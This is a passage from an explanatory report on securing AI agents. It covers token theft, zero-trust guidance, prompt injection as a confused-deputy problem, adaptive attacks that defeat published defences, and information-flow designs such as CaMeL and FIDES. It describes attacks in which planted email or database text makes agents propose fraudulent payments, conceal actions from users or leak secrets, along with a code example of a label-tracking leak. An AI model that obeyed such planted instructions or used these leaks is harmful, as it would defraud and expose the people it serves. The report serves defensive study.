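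Many companies skip these steps and give an application a token with broad access that works until somebody revokes it. Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams, held such tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, a service that stores customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google report, describes how a thief obtained these tokens and used them to steal data from many accounts.

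From 8 August until at least 18 August 2025, the thief exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The thief queried customer accounts, user lists, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched the results for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Larsen told the news site CyberScoop that Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. The number that lost data may be lower.

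The attackers' queries carried valid tokens of an approved application, so Salesforce answered them. The attack did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the attackers' first known use of them. The attackers did not need to deceive the model behind Drift, so even a perfectly reliable model would not have prevented the attack.

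Google's inquiry also found a case in which narrow access limited the damage. On 9 August the thief used other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens gave access only to accounts connected to Drift, not to other mailboxes in the same company.

A five-minute expiry would have helped less than it seems. Salesloft had to revoke refresh tokens as well as access tokens. A refresh token lasts longer and can be exchanged for new access tokens, so a thief who holds one can keep renewing access. Binding the tokens to a key on Drift's servers would have protected them better, unless the thief also controlled those servers. A policy engine might also have flagged the origin of the queries. Of the 20 internet addresses that Larsen and colleagues published, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and a commercial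 sales tool has little reason to use it.

### What carries over to agents

The protections that would have limited the Drift theft carry over well to agents because they do not depend on how a model works. Six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend nearly all of them in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026.

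Each agent should have its own identity and keys, and the company should refuse any agent that is missing from its register. According to NIST, people commonly share their passwords with agents or run agents under their own accounts. If a clerk does this with an assistant, the log records the assistant's payment proposals as the clerk's, and nobody can withdraw the assistant's access without also locking out the clerk. Agents should also have no standing privileges. The agencies want credentials for high-impact actions to exist only while the agent needs them, and they would forbid agents from changing their own privileges.

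A third measure is to check an agent's permissions again at each call. The agencies describe a customer support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component in the agent's workflow, and the agent keeps using the old approval to reach account functions that should have required a new check. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

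The agencies want a central decision point to verify identity and authority for every request. This is stricter than the 2020 design, which grants access for a session and allows the check to have happened "sometime recently". The stricter rule suits agents better, because an email the assistant reads mid-session can change what it does next.

Segmentation, which divides a network into parts with an enforcement point between them, would have kept the attacker away from billing. The invoice company could divide the assistant's job in the same way, with one agent that reads the post but has no access to payments and another that proposes payments without reading the post. An attacker's words could still reach the second agent if the first can pass it free text, so the company would have to restrict the handover to a few fixed fields, such as supplier number and amount.

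### What a valid identity does not predict

Authentication establishes who is making a request. With conventional software, identity is also a good guide to behaviour, because a company can test one version of a payroll program and expect that version to treat similar input in the same way. A model's behaviour depends much more on the text it has just read. Suppose the assistant proposes a correct payment at 9:00 and, after reading a hostile email, a fraudulent one at 9:05. Every identity check gives the same result both times, because the assistant holds the same key, runs the same software and acts for the same clerk.

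The agencies also want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running "expected and unmodified code". For a model, the nearest equivalent is a signature on its weights, the file of trained numbers. The developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the file does, and signs it with a private key. Before loading the file, the company computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one. This check is worth doing because it detects a file that somebody has swapped or altered since the developer signed it.

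The fingerprint's further value depends on what the company knows about the file. For the seL4 kernel, a fingerprint would be very useful because it would show that the code running is the code covered by a mathematical proof. A model has no such proof. If training gave it a tendency to approve doubtful invoices, the developer has signed a file that contains that tendency. And a hidden instruction in an email changes the model's output without changing its weights, so the signature remains valid during the attack.

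Zero trust partly addresses unpredictable behaviour. Rose and colleagues recommend that the policy engine compare each request with what the same user or program normally does. In their example, a personnel officer who usually opens 20 to 30 employee records a day opens more than 100, and the engine raises an alert. An engine that evaluated each request separately would miss this, because the officer is allowed to open each record.

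The comparison needs a stable baseline of normal behaviour. The invoice assistant may have one, since it does the same job on about 1,000 emails a day. A general office agent that plans a trip in the morning and reorganises a customer database in the afternoon probably doesn't. If its owner widens the limits until both tasks pass, the limits will catch little. A new model can also change the behaviour of every agent built on it at once, and the company must then collect a new baseline before its alerts are useful again.

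Even a stable baseline records only what the assistant usually does. If the model learned in training to approve doubtful invoices, it will have done so since it was deployed, and the engine will treat those approvals as normal. Baselines are better suited to catching someone who steals an agent's credentials and uses them clumsily, and the agencies recommend them as one of several kinds of monitoring.

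An agent can still do harm within its permissions. Rose and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that an attacker with a personnel officer's credentials and computer may still be able to open the employee database. They also warned that an attacker might trick a software agent into acting on the attacker's behalf, though they had in mind agents that administer network security.

Careful delegation prevents some misuse of an agent's authority. The agencies imagine an agent that installs software updates and can write anywhere on the company's computers. An insider without administrator rights asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. It is a confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority for someone who lacks it. If the agent's token had included only permissions that the insider also held, the deletion would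 have failed.

The same remedy does not protect the invoice company, because the clerk is entitled to propose payments. Suppose a cleaning firm on the supplier list, which works without purchase orders, sends 50 false invoices for €900 each in one day. Every proposal gets its own valid token, names an account on record and stays below the €5,000 limit, so the company could lose €45,000 without any breach of the access rules. A cap on each supplier's daily total would prevent most of that loss, but it requires counting across requests, which a token for one payment cannot do. The cap also would not stop a firm that sends one false invoice a month.

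An agent may also be able to reach more than its formal permissions allow. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may gain more access by exploiting a software flaw or finding a forgotten credential. For example, an invoice assistant with a properly restricted token is still dangerous if it can read a file containing an old administrator password.

### Official advice and a vendor's framework

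The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", never to grant them broad or unrestricted access, and to consider whether a simpler solution would do. They also warn of a case much like that of the invoice assistant. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The records look legitimate because every action carries the trusted agent's identity.

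Read strictly, this advice rules out the invoice assistant, which handles bank details and starts payments that are hard to recover. The company could reply that the assistant only proposes payments, which are harmless until something else approves them. The guidance leaves room for that argument, since organisations are meant to classify each action by its likely impact and whether they can reverse it. But safety then depends entirely on the approval step. If a clerk approves 200 proposals before lunch, classifying them as low-risk understates the company's exposure.

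The advice to restrict the use of agents is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, which says that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence and recommends controls for high-stakes actions. The document reports no tests of how much any of these controls reduces harm. The agencies recommend containment, rollback and human approval before high-impact actions, each of which can limit the damage when an agent with valid credentials does the wrong thing. The restriction on use is still the soundest part of the document, because it lowers the stakes even if those controls fail.

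NIST is at an earlier stage. The draft concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published in February 2026, consists largely of questions. These include how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict the actions it will need, how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and how an agent could convey the intent behind an action. No token format can settle the last question for a language model, because the stated intent would be more text from the same unverifiable component. The proposed project covers agents inside an organisation but not those from untrusted sources, so it would exclude a supplier's agent that writes to the invoice assistant.

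The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk due in November. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs the project and plans to build an example system and publish a practical guide. It has released a summary of the responses and is still collecting comments, according to the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page uses SI, for "super intelligence", where the paper used AI.

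Vendors also offer ready-made plans. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) presents a framework with three tiers (Foundation, Advanced and Optimized) and eight phases of work. Much of it matches what the agencies recommend, including cryptographic identities, permissions for each task, isolation, and the assumption that a breach has already happened. It gives more weight to speed, on the grounds that AI now helps attackers turn a newly found flaw into a working attack within hours.

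The two disagree about where agents should be used. Anthropic matches its tiers to an organisation's maturity and tolerance for risk, and offers help with compliance in healthcare, finance and government, where much of the work is sensitive and not low-risk. Anthropic sells the models that run such agents, so it has a commercial reason to treat the question as a choice of tier. It does admit, against that interest, that "traditional access controls won't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions", although the same page also promotes its security product.

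## Instructions hidden in data: why the standard repair does not carry over

When a hostile email makes the invoice assistant propose a fraudulent payment, the assistant has treated data as an instruction. Conventional software has long had the same weakness, and attackers have used it to copy whole databases. Engineers found a repair that works wherever programmers apply it, so developers look for the same one in language models.

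### The repair in conventional software

The best-known case is SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose the invoice company has a page for searching suppliers by name. The two lines below show the program's request to the database before and after the repair.

```
Before:  query("SELECT * FROM suppliers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
After:   query("SELECT * FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?", name)
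```

The first version pastes the name into the command between single quotation marks. If someone searches for O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the name early and the database reads "Brien" as part of the command, which only causes an error. But an attacker can type SQL after the apostrophe, such as a condition that is always true, and the database then returns every supplier's record.

The second version, a parameterised query, sends the command and the name separately. The database first analyses the command, which commits it to comparing one column with one value. It then uses the name as the value marked by the question mark. Whatever the name contains, the database can only compare it with the names on file, so O'Brien works and the attacker's text matches nobody, without the programmer having to recognise hostile input.

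Processors apply the same idea to memory. Attackers used to send a program more input than it had reserved space for, so that the surplus overwrote neighbouring memory, and then made the processor run the bytes they had sent. Making each region of memory either writable or executable, but never both, stopped this. Attackers then began stringing together fragments of the program's own code, so the repair ended one class of attack but not memory corruption. Parameterised queries have held up better. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and that websites now rarely suffer from it.

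### One sequence of tokens

For each email, the software around the invoice assistant joins the developer's instructions, the clerk's request, the email and the results of earlier tool calls into one sequence of tokens. The model computes the next token from the whole sequence, applying the same trained weights to all of it. It has no equivalent of the database's separate steps for interpreting the command and comparing the value, so the software cannot put the email anywhere that guarantees it will be treated only as data.

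Developers place markers around the different parts of the input and train models to give the developer's instructions priority. But the markers are also tokens, and the model's response to them is a tendency learned in training, whereas the database's code determines how it handles the question mark placeholder in a query.

The right separation is also hard to define. An invoice has to influence what the assistant does, because it supplies the amount and often a request the assistant should follow, such as "please quote reference 4471". Other agents depend even more on instructions they find while working. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points to tool descriptions and skills (files of instructions that an agent loads when a task needs them). Web browsers face a comparable problem when a page loads scripts from another site. However, the browser can usually identify the address each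 script came from, the site's owner can list the permitted sources, and the browser can confine outside content to a frame with few powers. An agent often cannot establish where an instruction came from, and although it is trained to give some instructions less weight, that training confines them only some of the time.

Even perfect separation would leave the company exposed to false data. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, treats false data as a separate kind of attack and gives the example of attackers supplying the values for a financial transaction. A forged invoice with a new account number need not contain any instruction to the model, so a defence that looks for hidden instructions would miss it. The reference monitor still refuses the payment.

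### The confused deputy

David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete repair, and proposes the confused deputy as a better model. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced that term in a 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*, about a company that sold time on its computers.

The company offered its users a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

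The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and when it opened a file, the system did not distinguish which authority it was using. Capabilities remove this ambiguity. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and carries permission to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file. Users have no capability for the billing file, so they cannot give one to the compiler. The compiler writes debugging output with the user's capability and statistics with its own, and it never has to check whether a request is legitimate.

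This works because the compiler's code keeps the two capabilities apart. The line that writes the debugging output always uses the user's capability. A model has no such line, so when the invoice assistant reads a stranger's email while holding the clerk's permission to propose payments, both the clerk's request and the email can shape its next tool call. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair a classic confused deputy, but they can only make a model's confusion less likely and less harmful.

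The post recommends designing for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the model's tools. For the invoice assistant, that means assuming any stranger with an email account could look up supplier records and propose payments. If the company would not accept that, it needs limits outside the model. If it cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests, the job may not suit a language model.

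David C also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, the rule would stop the invoice assistant from proposing any payment once it had opened its first email. A company can follow it only by separating the part of the system that reads from the part that acts, as designs that limit what an injected model can do already do.

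Opinions differ on how certain it is that no full repair exists. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, writes that "preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* only conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. David C says there is a good chance that no complete repair will come. The more cautious wording better fits the evidence, which consists mainly of defences that failed.

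### Defences against attackers who adapt

Much of that evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to make a model break its developer's rules. Most of the defences were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero, typically against fixed lists of known attacks or generic automated ones. The paper instead used adaptive attackers, who try an input, look at the result and revise the input to suit the defence. Some were programs, and others were people in an online competition with more than 500 entrants. The programs broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The table gives the results for several prompt injection defences.

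| Defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | mark the untrusted text, or repeat the user's task after it | over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | train the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | have a separate detector scan the text for attacks | over 90% |
| PIGuard | same | 71% |
| MELON | run the model again without the user's task and look for the same tool calls | 95% |

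Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded only about 2% of the time on AgentDojo, which made the model look as good as a monitor with model-written rules. Nasr and colleagues then attacked it on the same benchmark and showed that the low figure had mostly measured how poorly old attacks work against a model trained to resist them. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tried, with success rates above 50%.

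These attackers had better conditions than most criminals would. They had ample computing power, and the programs that attacked the detectors received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which someone emailing the invoice company would not. But the human attackers often had little feedback either, and together they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited part of a defence because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

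### Measured rates in 2026

Nasr and colleagues noted that training had made image classifiers meaningfully more robust when it generated new attacks throughout instead of using attacks collected beforehand. OpenAI has since applied this idea to language models on a large scale. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), the company trains an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside models that defend. It rewards the attacker for causing failures and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their task. OpenAI then uses GPT-Red's attacks to train the models it sells. One of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

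Indirect injections, which arrive in material such as emails and web pages, matter more to the invoice company. OpenAI's newest model at the time scored above 97% on several tests of defence against them. According to the trade-press report *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), that model's successor, GPT-6 Sol, reached 97.13% in October, which means almost 3% of attacks still succeeded.

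Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

Public competitions provide a check from outside the laboratories. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the security firm Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants planted text in something the agent would read, such as an email or a code file, and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and did not reveal it in its final answer to the user. In one scenario, an assistant marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it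 out of its summary.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound for attacks of this kind, since participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. But the average mixes beginners with experts, so a skilled attacker probably does better than 3%. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in commercial use.

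Newer models do better. Schneier quotes results on a Gray Swan benchmark from Anthropic's July 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. Attackers had up to 15 attempts at each target and succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. The figure for the previous OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, was 20.8%, so OpenAI's large gains on its own direct-injection tests hardly show on this benchmark. Anthropic published the comparison and its own model came first, but the benchmark belongs to an outside firm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test, but also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions.

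The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios when Anthropic's additional safeguards were on. Without them, the success rate was 3.7%. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is good evidence that the rate with safeguards is low, but not that it is zero. If the true rate were 2.3% and the scenarios were independent, a test of this size would find no successes about one time in 20.

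Developers are hard to compare because they don't report the same injection tests. VentureBeat, a technology news site, found in mid-2026 that Anthropic reported results for four kinds of agent and showed how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave one score for one kind of agent in its GPT-5.5 system card, and Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

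### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 0.1%, which is lower than most of the figures above, 1,000 attempts give 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, roughly the same as 100 attempts at 1%. For any small p, 1/p attempts give about 63%, because (1 − p) raised to the power 1/p is close to 1/e, or 0.37. If a model is ten times as robust, an attacker therefore has to send about ten times as many emails for the same chance of success.

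Real attempts are not independent, and some published results show how much this matters. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol from Schneier.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
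| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |

The formula overstates the danger in every row, probably because targets differ. Some fail after a few attempts and others resist almost everything, so further attempts add less risk than they would if they were independent. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts. The invoice company cannot tell from an average which kind of target its assistant is. Persistence still helps attackers. In the Gray Swan competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts until the end.

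Defenders of model training reply that a low attack success rate is valuable even if it never reaches zero, because the attacker has to make more attempts. A thousand hostile emails in one day would double the invoice company's email, and somebody would notice. Failed attempts also leave traces, such as refused tool calls. David C recommends watching for these because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack. The argument is a good one when the attacker has chosen one company and must practise on its live system.

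It is weaker against an attacker who doesn't mind which company the attack succeeds against. One email to each of 1,000 companies gives the same 63% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent, and no company sees more than one attempt. Attackers can also practise on one model and may then succeed against another. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several model families.

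Whether a rate of 0.1% is acceptable therefore depends on what a successful injection can achieve. An attacker who gets the system to propose a payment to a new account may receive the money unless a monitor checks every account number and refuses the proposal.

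## Tracking where data came from: information flow control and fixed plans

The monitor can refuse an unknown account number because the company keeps a list of known ones. No such list exists for most of the data the invoice assistant handles, and the monitor cannot detect an account number disguised as an invoice number. Information flow control lets the monitor check where a value came from and who may see it. Software labels data as it enters the system, carries the labels through every copy and combination, and checks them before an action. Dorothy Denning published the underlying mathematics for ordinary programs in 1976.

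### Labels and their exceptions

An integrity label records whether outsiders could have influenced a value, and a secrecy label records who may learn it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the usual rules. In the simplest scheme, every value is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. Anything made from several values is untrusted if one of them is untrusted, and secret if one of them is secret. A finer scheme uses sets of people. Let R(x) be the set of people who may read x, and W(x) the set who could have written it. A value z made from x and y then gets

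R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y) and W(z) = W(x) ∪ W(y).

Suppose the accounts department may read the records of both the printing firm and the cleaning firm, but each firm may read only its own. Only the accounts department may then read a text that draws on both records. A payee sees a payment's reference line on its bank statement, so the monitor refuses to send the cleaning firm a payment whose reference line contains the printing firm's bank details. The monitor relies on these reading permissions, so it does not have to recognise an account number, however well an attacker has disguised it.

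Integrity labels protect against the forged change of bank details. The software labels an email from a stranger as untrusted, and any account number taken from that email gets the same label. The payment tool accepts only trusted account numbers, so it rejects this one.

These rules would stop most useful work if they had no exceptions. Endorsement is an exception that lets a system treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose, for example after a clerk has phoned the supplier to confirm a new account. Declassification lets the system release a particular piece of information derived from secret records, such as the month's total spending. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns against endorsing data just because they have a valid signature, since a signature shows where data came from, not whether they are correct. For example, a thief who controls a supplier's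 mailbox can send properly signed email.

Even a routine payment needs an endorsement. In the model of Costa and colleagues, the result of a tool call inherits the labels of the call's arguments. The assistant looks up a supplier by the name in the email, so the record it gets back, including the account number, is labelled untrusted. The label is accurate, because the sender chose which record the assistant fetched. The company can reasonably endorse the account number anyway, since the sender could only choose among accounts already on file. But a listed supplier might then receive money that the company owes to another.

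### Why one email restricts everything

To apply these rules, software must track which inputs went into each output. The inputs are obvious for a line of code that adds two numbers. But a model computes every token from its whole input, so to be safe the software must assume that the output depends on all of it and attach every label. Once the invoice assistant has read one stranger's email, everything it writes is untrusted. If it has also read two suppliers' records, only the accounts department may see what it writes. Researchers call this spread of labels "label creep" or "label explosion".

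Costa and colleagues tested how label rules affect task completion on AgentDojo, using an ordinary agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Without the rules, the agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and 93.3% of those in a simulated Slack workspace. With the rules in force, it completed 37.5% and 20.0%, a drop large enough that a company with such an agent would probably switch the rules off.

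### CaMeL: a plan written before any email is read

Most current designs avoid the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the dual LLM (large language model) pattern. A privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed the idea into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL would handle invoices as follows.

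1. A clerk asks the assistant to process the day's invoices. The privileged model reads this request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen any email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program fetches an email, the interpreter labels the text with its source and its permitted readers.
3. The program passes the email to the quarantined model, which returns the supplier's name and the amount in a fixed format.
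4. The interpreter stores these answers under the email's labels and passes the labels on to anything the program computes from them. The privileged model knows the names of the variables but not their contents.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool, which examines the arguments and their labels.

The central part of the program might look like this:

```
email   = read_next_email()
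invoice = ask_quarantined_model("find supplier and amount", email)
record  = look_up_supplier(invoice.supplier)
propose_payment(record.account, invoice.amount)
```

The policy for the last line could require the account number to come from the supplier records but allow the amount to come from an email, perhaps after checking it against the purchase order.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can take only paths that the program already contains, and the program depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which checks such claims by machine, finds the same for a fixed plan. An injection cannot add a tool call and can only make one of the quarantined model's answers wrong. A hostile email can therefore still change €840 to €8,400,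 but it cannot make the assistant forward the supplier list, because no line of the program forwards anything.

A wrong answer can also decide which branch of the program runs. If the plan pays urgent invoices at once and holds the others for a week, an attacker can make an invoice look urgent to get it paid at once. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer screen, where a fake button can make the agent take a dangerous path that its plan allows. Plans for such agents need about ten times as many tool calls and branches as those for AgentDojo, so an attacker has more paths to choose from.

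### The planner and the tracker as weak points

CaMeL moves the model that reads email outside the trusted computing base, but the privileged model, which writes the plan, stays partly inside it. If training had given the privileged model a tendency to approve doubtful invoices, it could write a plan to approve them even without an injection. The label rules would still apply to that plan, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that CaMeL's policies can block some unsafe calls even when the plan is corrupt. However, the policies will not block a payment to a listed supplier for work nobody did.

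The software that tracks labels must also be correct, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found leaks in CaMeL's. One has a form that researchers have known for decades. Suppose an outsider wants to learn whether a secret price is above €800:

```
a = True
b = True
if price > 800: a = False
if a: b = False
if b: send_email(outsider, "yes")
```

If the price is above 800, the third line changes `a`, and CaMeL labels it secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `b` remains true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. Otherwise, `b` becomes false and no email goes out. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch it runs, so it does not account for what the skipped branch reveals about the price.

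Another leak is outside the interpreter, in the loop CaMeL uses to retry failed programs. This loop does not track labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time. An attacker who can only send email would find these leaks hard to use, because the privileged model writes the programs and does not read the attacker's text. A privileged model with its own objectives could write a leaking program itself.

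Later designs check the plan before running it. *SPA* (2026) goes through the plan in order and gives every step inside a conditional or loop the label of the data that control that conditional or loop. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) has the agent write code in Scala, and the compiler rejects code that could send classified data to an unauthorised destination. Garby and colleagues go furthest. They wrote a small language for agents and used the proof assistant Lean to prove that its interpreter tracks labels correctly. The proof treats the model as a source of random text, so it needs no specification of what the model should say.

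Fixing a plan in advance can also avoid Schneider's limit on monitors, which can check only the steps taken so far. *CaMeLoT* uses temporal logic to check properties of whole runs, including whether a required event eventually happens.

### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, and tested it against Randori, an agent they wrote in their own language. Some CaMeL runs under attack did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

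| System | Model | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, label rules off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, label rules off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, label rules on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, label rules on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, label rules on | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, label rules on | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

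With so few tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points, but the drop when CaMeL's rules are turned on is large, and it appears elsewhere. Garby and colleagues cite results from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), in which CaMeL completed 7 of 21 Slack tasks with its rules on, and a rival system fell from 15 to 8. Many of the lost tasks require the agent to read a document and act on its contents, which the rules forbid.

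The fixed plan stopped nearly all the attacks without any label rules. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the plan for the user's task never contains the call that the attacker needs. In the other 47, an attacker would have to trick the quarantined model into returning a particular false value, which an adaptive attacker would probably manage more often than AgentDojo's fixed attacks did. One of the few exceptions was a task that tells the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely. CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool, so whoever wrote the file controlled the agent.

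Both successful attacks on Randori came from a similar task, in which the agent had to make whatever payment a text file specified and the attacker had replaced the file. Garby and colleagues point out that four independent systems fail on cases of this kind, and they regard this as the limit of flow control. Labels can show that the file came from outside, but not that the bill in it is false.

A fixed plan can reduce the number of tasks agents complete, even without label rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no policies on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before receiving any of that output, so the researchers first had to add the exact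 output format to every tool description.

### FIDES: hiding only what would restrict the agent

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets its planner choose each step after seeing the result of the last, as an ordinary agent does. When a tool returns data whose label would restrict the conversation, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, while leaving trusted fields visible.

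Sometimes the planner needs a fact about the hidden text, such as whether an email contains an invoice. It can send the question to a quarantined model and restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. FIDES records the form in the label, and a policy may let the planner act on a yes or no from an untrusted email but not on free text. A yes or no carries one bit and a choice among eight categories carries three, so an attacker can falsify such an answer but cannot fit an instruction into it.

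FIDES offers a narrower guarantee for secrets than CaMeL's stricter successors. It tracks data that the agent copies into a tool call, but not what an observer can infer from the calls the agent makes. If the assistant emails a supplier only when a secret credit limit has been exceeded, the supplier can infer from the email that the limit was exceeded. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would mean forbidding almost every call with public effects once the agent has been able to read a secret.

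On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without label rules and none against FIDES with them. Under the rules, FIDES completed 52.5% of banking tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks, well above the ordinary agent under the same rules. But it completed only 41% of travel tasks, compared with the ordinary agent's 73%, because the rules let many travel tools work with untrusted data, so the hidden variables hindered FIDES without helping it. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks.

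These figures depend on a convenient labelling rule: the researchers labelled a field untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This tests the mechanism cleanly, but a company does not know which fields its attackers will use. If it labels every field that an outsider could have written as untrusted, its system will be better protected but will complete fewer tasks.

### When one agent instructs another

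Protecting each agent separately does not protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one CaMeL agent coordinated two others, one that queried a database and one that sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to also email the data to an outside address.

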